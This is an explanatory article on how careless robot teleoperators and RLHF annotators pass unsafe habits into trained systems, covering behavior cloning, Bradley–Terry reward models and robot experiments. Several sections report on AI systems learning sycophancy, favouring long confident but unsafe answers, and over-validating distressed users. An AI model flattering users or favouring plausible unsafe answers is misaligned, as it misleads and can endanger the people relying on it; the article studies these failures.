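# How careless human demonstrators and annotators teach AI systems unsafe behavior

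## How human carelessness gets into training data

Many robots and language models learn from people, some by copying recorded human actions and others by learning to produce the outputs that human judges prefer. Either way, the trained system can pick up those people's habits, including bad ones.

For example, an operator might steer a robot arm from a distance (teleoperation) to put a box of crackers on a shelf while cameras and sensors record the run. The operator is in a hurry, pushes the box straight in and knocks over a wineglass standing nearby. The software still records the run as a success because the box is on the shelf, and the run goes into the training set with the careful ones.

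The scene is invented, but *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) simulates the same task with the same objects. In one of its experiments, the task counted as complete once the box lay fully within the shelf and the gripper had let go, whatever the state of the glass.

### Copying recorded actions

Imitation learning trains a system on recorded demonstrations. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. In the simplest form, behavior cloning, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's next action.

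One recorded attempt at a task, from start to finish, is an episode. At each moment of the episode the recorder stores the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the command the operator gave. Training then adjusts the policy until, given the stored images and positions, it assigns a high probability to the operator's command. For observations $o$ and actions $a$ from a dataset $D$, it minimizes

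$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$. This quantity falls as the policy comes to match the operator. It has no term for the wineglass, so a push that topples the glass is as good a target as a push that clears it.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, one attraction of learning from demonstrations is that they capture behavior that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. They capture carelessness in the same way. The recording contains both the right grip for the cup and the shove at the shelf, though nobody wrote down either. Because a policy blends many episodes, it may not pick up a rare or erratic habit. Some unsafe acts also have causes other than the demonstrator. The survey warns that a policy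 can imitate its data closely and still fail in use because it meets situations that the demonstrations never covered.

For language models, the demonstrations are written example answers. In the standard method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers take a model that only continues text and train it on carefully written questions and answers. The model learns to predict the next word fragment from the text so far, just as models trained on physical demonstrations learn to predict the next motor command from a camera image. If a writer copies out a plausible drug dose without checking it, the model learns to produce that sort of sentence. However, Lambert writes in the book's September 2026 version that machine-generated answers have largely replaced human ones, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

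### Judgments that become a reward

People also shape language models by judging their outputs. A model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator (a person who labels, ranks, grades or writes examples for training) marks the better one. That mark is a preference label. Thousands of such labels train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$,

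$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. If the two answers score 3.0 and 1.2, the predicted chance that an annotator picks the first is about 86%. Training moves the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

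Suppose an annotator with a quota to fill compares two answers about a blocked drain. One is short and plain, while the other is long, tidy and confident, but its fifth step is to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which gives off toxic gas. The annotator skims both and picks the long one. One such label has little effect, but if many annotators choose length and confidence without reading to the end, the reward model will learn to score length and confidence highly. Bista lists both tendencies among the known weaknesses of preference data.

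A careless demonstration gives the model an example of bad behavior in a particular setting. When annotators judge answers carelessly, they set a bad standard that training then applies to answers no annotator saw.

Human carelessness can still enter training data by this second route in 2026. Lambert writes that academic work finds AI-generated preference labels perform about as well as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Using an AI judge does not guarantee cleaner labels either, because its own biases pass into the data, as Bista notes.

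### The causes, and which of them are careless

An unsafe example can have several causes, and they need different remedies. More rest will not fix a bad camera angle.

Haste means hurrying at the expense of care, and risk tolerance is how much chance of harm a person accepts in exchange for speed or ease. The two often occur together. In *DexDICE* (2026), a single operator used a joystick to drive a wheeled robot past obstacles, recording ten aggressive runs that were fast and possibly unsafe and ten conservative runs that were slow and safe. Because the same person recorded both sets, they differ more in driving style than in skill. A policy trained only on the safe runs more than doubled the time to the goal, which shows why an operator might be tempted to drive aggressively. Haste and risk tolerance can also occur separately. A hurried operator may never notice a wineglass, while a risk-tolerant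 one sees it, judges the gap wide enough and continues at an ordinary pace.

A shortcut is a quicker or easier way to finish a task by skipping care it requires. Balaji and colleagues designed most of their household tasks to include one, such as slamming or forcing a door or drawer instead of closing it gently. An annotator can take a shortcut by reading only the first paragraph of each answer and guessing at the rest.

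Inattention is harder to catch because the work continues at its normal rate. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for "autopilot" behavior, where an annotator repeats the same label without deliberating. Among three annotators, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, with a clear trend in two of the three. Run length is an imperfect sign of inattention, since more one-sided material would also lengthen the runs. But agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the same late batches where the longest runs clustered.

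The study treats autopilot as a symptom of fatigue, the loss of capacity that comes with sustained work. Robot operators also tire physically. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer team, 2026) describes device tests in which people reported discomfort after about 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset, compared with 62 minutes at a flat screen. Discomfort does not necessarily lead to errors, and the tests covered only nine sessions per device, with two especially short headset sessions left out of the average. *FieldGen* (2025) describes operators who tire mentally and slip into stereotyped motions, but presents this as background, not as a measured result.

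Lack of skill can look like carelessness. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* that novice operators often finish the task with inefficient motion and repeated corrections. A novice may know what a good demonstration looks like and still fail to produce one while controlling many joints from an awkward viewpoint with poor depth cues. Practice helps a great deal. In the Maniformer team's records, six operators went from roughly 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. Some tasks are too hard for nearly everyone. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026), attempts to collect data on three delicate tasks, including serving wine, succeeded 0–10% of the time without software guardrails and 70–90% with them.

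Other errors come from a lack of information. A bottle can fall behind the furniture, out of the camera's view, and the operator has no way to know. Annotators also lack information when their instructions are vague. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that without a clear account of their role, some will guess what the developers want, some will apply an outside standard, and some will decide on their own authority. Forms that require an answer make this worse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that an unsure annotator who must give a rating may record something that is not a preference.

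Even careful demonstrations can fail to teach a task if the demonstrator acts on information the learner lacks. The Maniformer team put a block outside the robot's initial view and asked operators to pick it up with the nearer arm. The operators could see the block themselves and chose correctly, but the policy trained on their episodes picked the correct arm only 50% of the time, no better than chance. A policy trained on episodes in which operators first made the robot lean over and look chose correctly 100% of the time.

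Finally, equipment can make any operator behave awkwardly. If the video lags, the operator sees an overshoot only after it has happened, waits, and corrects. In the Maniformer team's simulated trials, 200 milliseconds of added delay raised the time needed to reach a two-centimeter target from about 13 seconds to 26. Stiff controls can also raise the force of contact. When an experienced operator opened a door, peak force reached 120.5 newtons under rigid position control and 34.6 under a control mode that yields to contact. Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) add in *Hybrid Imitation Learning* that some motions, such as turning a wrist through several full revolutions, are trivial for a robot but nearly impossible for the person steering it.

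A person is careless when they have the skill, information and equipment to take the care a task requires but do not take it. Haste, shortcuts and inattention usually count as carelessness. Risk tolerance counts when the person accepts a danger that the task does not allow. Fatigue is better described as a cause of carelessness than as a kind of it, and much of the responsibility may lie with whoever set the length of the shift. Errors that result from a lack of skill, a lack of information or bad equipment are not careless, even when they produce bad data.

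The test is hard to apply afterward because the data seldom include the cause. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note that an analyst of preference data typically has the prompts, the answers, the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes an annotator ID. Workload, breaks and time on task are usually missing. They also separate an annotator's passing state from stable traits such as background and beliefs. The same person may judge differently at the end of a hard week, and people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. This is a hypothesis about RLHF labels, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

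### Success and safe success

A check on task success covers only whether the robot reached the goal, which for the shelf means the position of the box and the gripper. It doesn't cover anything else that happened on the way, to the glass or to the robot itself. Operators also learn little from it. Narayanan and colleagues note that success or failure is often the only feedback an operator gets, and that poor episodes are found later, when someone cleans the dataset.

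Balaji and colleagues use two measures. The task completion rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal, and the safe completion rate is the share that reach it without damage, which their simulator estimates from forces, heat and liquid. The two rates can differ widely, so a high task completion rate is little evidence that a robot avoids damage. GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so safely in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts and did so safely in 8%. These results don't establish that careless demonstrators were at fault, because the model had not been trained on those particular tasks and may have lacked the ability to do them safely.

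Annotation has a similar gap, because a completed label counts as finished work whether or not the annotator read both answers. Comparing annotators with one another is a stronger check, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that it does not remove a bias the annotators share. For example, two hurried annotators who both pick the longer answer will still agree.

Inefficient demonstrations are also not necessarily harmful. An operator who pauses, backs up and takes a roundabout path wastes time, and a policy may learn to do the same, but nothing breaks. Some slow motions are useful, such as leaning over to find a block. But a push that topples a wineglass may be short, smooth and quick. Narayanan and colleagues score the robot's movements on smoothness, stalling, needless opening and closing of the gripper, and motion near the limits of its range. None of these measures would detect the broken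 glass. Evidence that policies inherit clumsy motion therefore doesn't show, by itself, that they inherit dangerous motion.

Several kinds of evidence help show how much unsafe learned behavior comes from these human causes. Theory describes the conditions under which errors survive training. Experiments on robots and annotators can isolate a cause, usually on a small scale. Workplace reports document the pressures on people but don't trace their effects to a particular model. Cases from deployed products show human habits in real use, but rarely with a controlled comparison. Trials of live feedback and data cleaning test whether better examples make the trained system safer.

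## What theory says a learner keeps and what it averages out

Behavior cloning can preserve even a rare careless habit. The policy learns how often people took each action, and when it is run in the simplest way, by sampling actions at those rates, it acts carelessly about as often as they did.

### Copying the mixture

Take all the moments that look alike to the robot, with the box in the gripper and a wineglass beside the shelf. Suppose operators steered around the glass in 90% of them and pushed straight in during the other 10%. If the policy gives the push a probability of $q$, its average training loss at these moments is

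$$-0.9\log(1-q)-0.1\log q$$

and the minimum lies at $q=0.1$. A policy that never pushed would do far worse by this measure, because it would give zero probability to something that did happen.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show that the same holds for any group of demonstrators. If $k$ people contribute equally, and person $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability $f_i(a\mid o)$, the best-fitting policy is their average:

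$$\hat f(a\mid o)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a\mid o)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match any pattern. Under those assumptions, the model performs as well as the demonstrators do on average, so it cannot beat the best of them.

A low rate of carelessness adds up over a long task. Suppose a task has five separate choices and operators were careless 10% of the time at each one. A policy without memory that imitates them makes each choice independently, so it finishes the task without a careless choice $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of the time. If operators were careless half the time, this falls to $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

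Whether the policy is then worse than the people depends on how the careless choices were spread among them. If every operator is careless at one choice in ten, 59% of the operators' own episodes are clean, the same as the policy's. If instead one operator in ten is always careless and the rest never are, 90% of the recorded episodes are clean but only 59% of the policy's are, because it switches between the two styles within a single attempt. If half the operators are always careless, the figures are 50% and 3%. A policy that takes its own earlier moves into account could avoid this, since a careful first move would predict a careful second one.

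The arithmetic also assumes that one mistake does not affect the next choice, which is often false for a robot. *Leveraging Human Risk Sensitivity for Enriching Imitation Learning* (Oh, 2024) describes how a small early error carries a policy into situations that were not recorded, where it is more likely to make further errors, however careful the demonstrations were. A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrators were careless.

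### Taking a vote instead

The best objection to these numbers is that developers don't have to run a policy at the recorded rates. They can first sharpen the probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling, where $\tau$ is called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a 90–10 split becomes roughly 99–1. Near zero, the policy always takes the most common action, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators.

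For the five-choice task, the chance of a clean finish changes as follows.

| Careless share of choices | Recorded rates | Temperature 0.5 | Most common action only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 94% | 100% |
| 40% | 8% | 16% | 100% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.3% | 0% |

So a vote removes a minority habit completely and makes a majority habit universal.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a rating ceiling. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, and if different players blunder in different places, the other players outvote each blunder. The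 model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its players, which the researchers link to less variety in its data.

The result depends on people making different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that low-temperature sampling works as long as the errors are uncorrelated. Fumbles probably come close to meeting this condition, because hands slip in many directions. Shortcuts are less likely to meet it, because the quick way past the glass is the same for everyone in a hurry.

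A learner may keep a shared shortcut even when most operators don't take it. Suppose 35% of operators pass the glass on the left, 25% pass it on the right, and 40% push straight in. Careful operators outnumber hurried ones, but they split between two routes, so pushing straight in is the most common action.

### Blending two actions into a third

Many robot policies output one continuous motion instead of choosing between distinct actions, and training penalizes the squared distance between that motion and the operator's. The motion with the lowest average penalty is the mean of the operators' motions, which may be a motion none of them made.

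Suppose the box needs 5 centimeters of clearance from the center of the glass. Careful operators pass 10 centimeters to the left, and hurried ones pass 6 centimeters to the right. If the two groups are equal in size, the mean path runs 2 centimeters to the left of center and hits the glass, even though no operator did. The policy hits the glass whenever hurried operators make up between about 31% and 94% of the total.

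Oh saw this failure on a real robot arm. The demonstrator alternated between reaching for two shafts that had an obstacle between them. Policies that could represent only one motion aimed between the shafts, hit the obstacle, and succeeded in none of ten attempts. Both demonstrated motions were safe, so averaging them caused the failure. Two policies that could represent several motions succeeded in four and seven of ten attempts when they learned from ordinary demonstrations. A third succeeded in all ten after Oh added small disturbances during the demonstrations, which made the demonstrator show how to recover.

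That last result suggests that cleaner data may not always be better, because a flawless set of demonstrations contains no recoveries from mistakes. If a demonstrator makes a careless mistake and then corrects it well, the correction may be worth keeping.

Averaging can also remove a danger. Say careful operators close a drawer at 5 centimeters per second, hurried ones slam it at 45, and damage starts at 30. The average speed stays below 30 until more than 62% of operators slam it. Averaging can therefore help when the safe actions all lie on one side of the dangerous ones, as with the drawer, but not when they lie on both sides, as with the glass. The robot experiments in the next section find a related split, in which policies copy detours but smooth out jerks.

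### Random and systematic errors in preference labels

Under the Bradley–Terry formula for preference labels, if annotators pick the safe answer with probability $p$, the fitted gap between the two scores is

$$r_{\text{safe}}-r_{\text{unsafe}}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose careful annotators pick the safe answer 80% of the time, for a gap of 1.39. Now let 20% of all labels come out reversed at random, as they might if people sometimes hit the wrong key. The safe answer wins when a correct choice stays correct or a wrong one flips:

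$$0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2=0.68$$

The gap shrinks to 0.75, but the order stays the same, as it does for any random flip rate below 50%. More labels reduce the standard error on the 68%, from nearly 5 percentage points with 100 labels to about half a point with 10,000. The 20% flip rate is only an illustration; experiments covered later measure how often real annotators contradict themselves.

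A shared shortcut, by contrast, can reverse the ranking. Suppose a share $s$ of annotators always picks the longer answer, which is unsafe, and the rest pick the safe answer 80% of the time. The safe answer then wins with probability $0.8(1-s)$, which falls below one half once $s$ exceeds 37.5%. At $s = 40\%$, the safe answer wins 48% of the time and gets the lower score. That is hard to distinguish from an even split with 100 labels, but with 10,000 it is four standard errors below 50%, so collecting more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

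Hardly anyone always picks the longer answer, though. If the biased group picks it 70% of the time, that bias alone reverses the order only when the group makes up more than 60% of annotators. A smaller group can still narrow the gap.

Longer answers are not always the unsafe ones, and data that includes both cases helps a reward model separate safety from length, but it does not remove the learned preference for length. Suppose the safe answer is the longer one in half the pairs, and 40% of annotators always choose by length. Annotators then choose the safe answer 88% of the time when it is longer and 48% of the time when it is shorter. A reward model that scores safety and length separately can fit both figures by giving about 0.96 points for being safe and 1.04 for being long. It correctly scores the safe answer higher when two answers are equally long, but it still scores a long unsafe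 answer slightly higher than a short safe one.

### How optimization enlarges a small bias

Training the language model on these scores can enlarge a small difference between them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the main result holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. In the idealized version, training reweights each answer by its score:

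$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. A trait becomes more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average weight $e^{\beta r}$ than answers without it. If the starting model never produces the trait, this stage cannot make it more common.

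The share of comparisons that unsafe answers win does not determine whether training makes them more common. Suppose the starting model gives a safe answer half the time and one of ten equally likely unsafe answers the other half. Nine of the ten are subtly unsafe and beat the safe answer in 60% of comparisons. The tenth is blatantly dangerous and beats it in only 1%. Unsafe answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly lower than the safe answer's because the tenth scores so badly. Very light training therefore makes unsafe answers a little rarer, while stronger training, with $\beta = 1$, raises their share from 50% to about 57%. By then the dangerous answer has almost vanished, so a check for blatant danger alone would show an improvement, even though the nine subtle answers have gained more share than the dangerous one lost.

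Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops a trait from growing, which is to deduct a fixed amount, 0.30 in this example, from the score of every answer that has the trait. But this requires a reliable detector of the trait, and a developer who could reliably detect subtly unsafe answers would have much less need for careful annotators.

Some evidence suggests that such tilts exist in practice. Shapira and colleagues took questions that included a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment does not show why the reward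 models had this tilt. The cause may not be carelessness, since annotators may have shared the false belief or found agreement kinder.

### The rater-state hypothesis

A bias can also come and go with the annotator's condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk extend the Bradley–Terry formula by letting each answer's score depend on a state $s$, such as calm or strained. The reward model never observes the state, so it fits the average over all of them:

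$$\bar p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid s)-r(x,y'\mid s)\big)\big]$$

In the simplest case, a fraction $f$ of labels comes from people whose state has shifted, which changes their chance of preferring one answer by $\delta$, so the average preference moves by $f\delta$. If 20% of labels come from strained annotators who are 15 percentage points more likely to favor a certain kind of answer, the overall preference moves by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%.

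A huge workforce dilutes the effect if annotators' states push them in different directions. But if strain pushes most of them the same way, the 3 points remain however many annotators there are.

If shared working conditions make annotators drift together, their labels also carry less independent information. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, $1+(n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to estimate but does not change its size, and a developer who treats the labels as independent will be overconfident in the estimate.

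Optimization can then amplify the shift. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% changes the score gap by about 0.12, and training multiplies the odds of the favored answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The odds rise by 13% at $\lambda = 1$ and more than triple at $\lambda = 0.1$. A shift too small to notice in the labels could therefore be obvious in the model's answers, at least in the ideal case where training reaches its optimum and no later stage undoes the shift.

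This remains a hypothesis: the values of $f$, $\delta$ and $\rho$ are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do make five testable predictions. The first concerns annotators: the longer they are exposed to distressing content, the more they should prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally. The other four concern models:

- Such validation should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
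- Models trained with different annotators under different conditions should differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected models should spend more of each answer validating a distressed user and less of it redirecting them toward help.
- On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, they should offer support more often and stock refusals less often.

Testing the first prediction requires company records that outsiders cannot see. The others could hold for a different reason, such as a company wanting a warmer model. All the predictions concern emotional strain rather than haste. The same algebra would apply to annotators who read less closely late in a shift, but that hypothesis would need its own predictions. Checking the reward model against held-out labels would not settle either hypothesis, because those labels may share the bias.

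### Inferring goals from behavior

A learner can also try to infer what the demonstrator wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function, a numerical statement of goals, that would explain the recorded behavior. A robot could then pursue the same goals in a kitchen where nobody has demonstrated anything. In principle this could filter out carelessness, because the robot would pursue the demonstrator's goals without repeating the slips.

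To do that, the learner needs a theory of how goals produce behavior. The usual one is noisy rationality, which holds that people choose better options more often but not always. Suppose pushing straight in saves one second and carries a 5% chance of breaking the glass. If breaking it is as bad as losing $C$ seconds, the theory predicts

$$P(\text{push})=\sigma(1-0.05\,C)$$

An operator who pushes 10% of the time appears to value the glass at about 64 seconds, and one who pushes 73% of the time appears to value it at zero. The second may only be in a hurry or comfortable with risk, but the learner cannot represent that, so it infers that broken glass does not matter.

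False beliefs cause a similar error. Suppose an operator does value the glass at 64 seconds but thinks the chance of breaking it is 1%. The learner, using the true 5%, infers a value of about 13 seconds. It undervalues the glass by a factor of five because the operator underestimated the risk by that factor.

How much this matters in general is disputed. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human behavior is far more complex than any of the standard theories, and they analyze how far a demonstrator can depart from each theory before the inferred goals are wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove results in both directions. When actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the theory of the human can produce a very large error in the inferred goal.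 But the proof relies on a contrived demonstrator whose oddities fall on exactly the recorded actions. Under a smoothness condition that many natural biases appear to satisfy, the expected squared error in the goal is at most proportional to the error in the theory:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side compares the inferred goal $\tilde\theta$ with the true one $\theta^*$. The right side measures how far the assumed behavior $\tilde\pi$ is from the real behavior $\pi^*$, and $c$ measures how sharply behavior depends on the goal.

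Their experiments support the milder result. In one, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with lava in it, where 30% of moves went astray, and underestimated how often that would happen. In another, ten people played a lunar-landing game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. In both, a better model of the demonstrator gave a better estimate of the goal. But the learner only had to infer the value of reaching the goal in the grid and the location of the landing pad in the game. It did not have to infer how bad an accident is, so the reassuring results may not extend to that.

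A biased demonstrator can be more informative than an ideal one if the learner knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) makes this point about shortsighted people, whose behavior varies more with their goals and so reveals more about those goals. In the glass example, suppose someone always picks the option they think is better. If they go around the glass knowing the risk is 5%, they must value it at more than 20 seconds, but if they think the risk is only 1%, they must value it at more than 100. However, recordings rarely include what the operator believed.

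Even perfect inference may recover the wrong person's goals. An operator paid by the item may truly not care about breaking a glass in a test kitchen, but the robot's eventual owner will care about broken glasses. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn. This seems to me the deeper problem with a risk-tolerant demonstrator, because no better theory of human behavior would fix it.

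### Reading caution as a sign of danger

If hurried people make harm look minor, careful people might reveal how serious it is. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, start from the fact that ordinary demonstrations don't show whether a person is avoiding a disaster or a nuisance. People take similar paths around a cliff and a puddle, but they slow down near the cliff and wouldn't give up that time for a puddle.

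Their test was a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side. The player chose a direction and also a level of care $c$. The move went as intended with probability $1-2^{-c}$, and each extra level cost the same amount, $k$. Suppose, to simplify, that every failed move leads to a loss $L$. Going from level $c-1$ to level $c$ then saves $2^{-c}L$ on average, so it is worth doing only if $L\ge k\,2^{c}$. A player who stops at level $c$ reveals that

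$$k\,2^{c}\le L\le k\,2^{c+1}$$

Level 3 implies a loss of 8 to 16 times the cost of one level of care, and level 10 implies more than 1,000 times that cost. Merely avoiding the cliff would set only a lower limit on the loss.

In the experiment, a standard method that ignored care learned from 10,000 simulated runs that the cliff was bad, but greatly underestimated how bad. The new method recovered the severity from 100 simulated runs and, much more roughly, from ten runs played by one of the two researchers. This shows that the idea can work when an expert states their level of care and chooses it well. The two methods ran under different rules of movement, so comparing them by number of runs is not fair.

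The signal is also fragile, because under this formula each level of care that a player skips halves the loss that the learner infers. Someone who stops at level 3 when level 10 was right makes the danger look 128 times smaller. Unless the learner can recognize a careless demonstrator, this method could underestimate danger even more severely than one that ignores care.

Real operators don't report their level of care, so Oh estimates it from speed. People tend to slow down where a task demands accuracy, so Oh's system learns where the demonstrator moved slowly and treats those places as risky. During training, the robot hands control back to the person when it is in a risky place and unsure what to do. In a simulation of steering through narrow gaps, 96% of training attempts succeeded with this rule, compared with 73% when the robot considered only its own uncertainty. However, the demonstrator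 in that simulation was a program Oh wrote to slow down near walls, and in the tests with a real robot, four people first practiced until they succeeded consistently.

The main objection, which Oh raises, is that a demonstrator who puts speed first may move fast even where the task needs precision. A careful operator who slows from 10 centimeters per second to 2 beside the glass gives the system a clear signal, but if a hurried one stays at 10, the space beside the glass looks as safe as the open table. Operators also slow down when the video lags or when they don't know the controls, so a system that treats every slow stretch as dangerous would ask for help in places where nothing could break.

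## Robot experiments on copied mistakes, pauses and detours

Whether human errors cancel out in training depends largely on whether people make them in the same places. In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied where ordinary people go wrong when controlling a robot. They set up a robot arm in a university atrium and recruited 40 passers-by. Each person had up to three minutes to practice with an Xbox controller, then a single attempt to pick up one of four jars of toppings and pour its contents over ice cream.

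The researchers replayed every attempt in a simulator. Two robotics experts marked the stretches that looked less than optimal, a third cross-checked them, and the team kept only the behaviors that appeared in both passes. They sorted these "sidetracks" into four kinds:

- exploration, such as trying out the controls
- mistakes, which do nothing for the task or set it back
- alignment, meaning back-and-forth nudges that bring the gripper closer to its target
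- pauses of at least a second

Although 33 of the 40 people completed the task, the average attempt contained about 14 sidetracks, which took up roughly 48% of the recorded time.

Fang and colleagues conclude that sidetracks cluster around changes of phase, such as the switch from approaching the jar to grasping it. They found 59% of mistakes, 52% of exploration and 38% of pauses within four seconds of such a change, in attempts that averaged 84 seconds. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the window, which the paper's wording leaves unclear. The task has seven phases, so there are six changes. If the window is four seconds in total, the six windows cover 29% of an attempt, and mistakes are about twice as common there as chance would predict. If it extends four seconds each way, the windows cover up to 57%, and the clustering mostly disappears. The pattern in space is clearer,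 with 73% of alignment beginning and ending within 10 centimeters of a jar or the cup. This is expected, because alignment by definition has a target.

The controller also affected how the arm moved. People used only one button or stick in 75% of the time steps in which the robot moved, so the arm traveled along one axis at a time, while an expert program would move it along several at once. Recruiting more beginners with the same controller wouldn't average this out, because they would tend to move the arm the same way. But people had only three minutes of practice, so it would be unfair to call them careless. Fang and colleagues also did not train a policy on the recordings.

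### What a policy keeps from a detour

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team at the robot company AgiBot reports training policies on flawed demonstrations. A two-armed robot had to move a block with its right arm and then do the same with its left. The team fine-tuned four copies of π0.5, a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, on 100 demonstrations each. One set was clean. In the other three, demonstrations with pauses and detours replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the clean ones. In these flawed demonstrations, the robot's wrist traveled 33% farther on average than in the clean ones, and its joints had about 1.8 times as much jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes.

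| Share of episodes with detours | Wrist path, demonstrations (m) | Wrist path, policy (m) | Jerk, demonstrations (rad/s³) | Jerk, policy (rad/s³) | Policy's task time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.94 | 3.29 | 3.23 | 25.3 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 3.82 | 3.28 | 28.6 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 1.06 | 4.73 | 3.98 | 29.5 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.13 | 5.46 | 4.21 | 32.6 |

From the clean set to the 80% set, the demonstrated path grew by 21.5 centimeters and the policy's path by 19.4, so the policy kept about 90% of the added distance. It kept only about 45% of the added jerk, and it needed 29% more time to finish the task. The team did not test why the policy kept more of the distance than the jerk. A plausible explanation is that jerks happen at different instants in different episodes, so a model that fits many episodes smooths them out, whereas a detour is a long motion that the robot can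 follow from start to finish.

Pauses carried over less consistently. The policy's brief slowdowns rose from 24 per ten episodes with clean data to 37 with half the data contaminated, then fell to 32 at the highest level of contamination. Its motion became less steady, with direction reversals rising from 3.2 to 10.0. This may be partly because such a policy plans a short burst of motion, carries it out, then plans the next. With only 20% of episodes contaminated, the mismatch in velocity between bursts grew from 36% to 58%, and the task took 3.3 seconds longer. Average jerk, a measure of smoothness, barely changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

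Operators caused only part of the wasted motion. The policy trained on clean data still took a path 11 centimeters longer than its demonstrations, more than half the increase that the worst contamination caused.

These results come from one task and one policy model. The team gives no margins of error for them and acknowledges that some of its experiments rest on a single training run. The robot was moving blocks, and the team measured inefficiency, not damage. If anything, the jerk result is mildly reassuring about safety, because abrupt motion is more like slamming a drawer than a detour is, and the policy reduced it.

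### Weaker operators and newer policies

For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues collected 300 simulated demonstrations per task from six people: two experienced operators, two adequate ones and two inexperienced ones. The data became part of robomimic, a widely used benchmark. According to *DIA* (2026), these demonstrations contain hesitations, retries and poor grasps, and attempts to place a square nut on a rod range from 123 to 1,051 time steps.

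On the nut task, a policy with no memory of earlier moments succeeded 59% of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations by the experienced pair, and 22% when trained on 100 by the inexperienced pair. A policy with memory succeeded 66% and 39% of the time, respectively.

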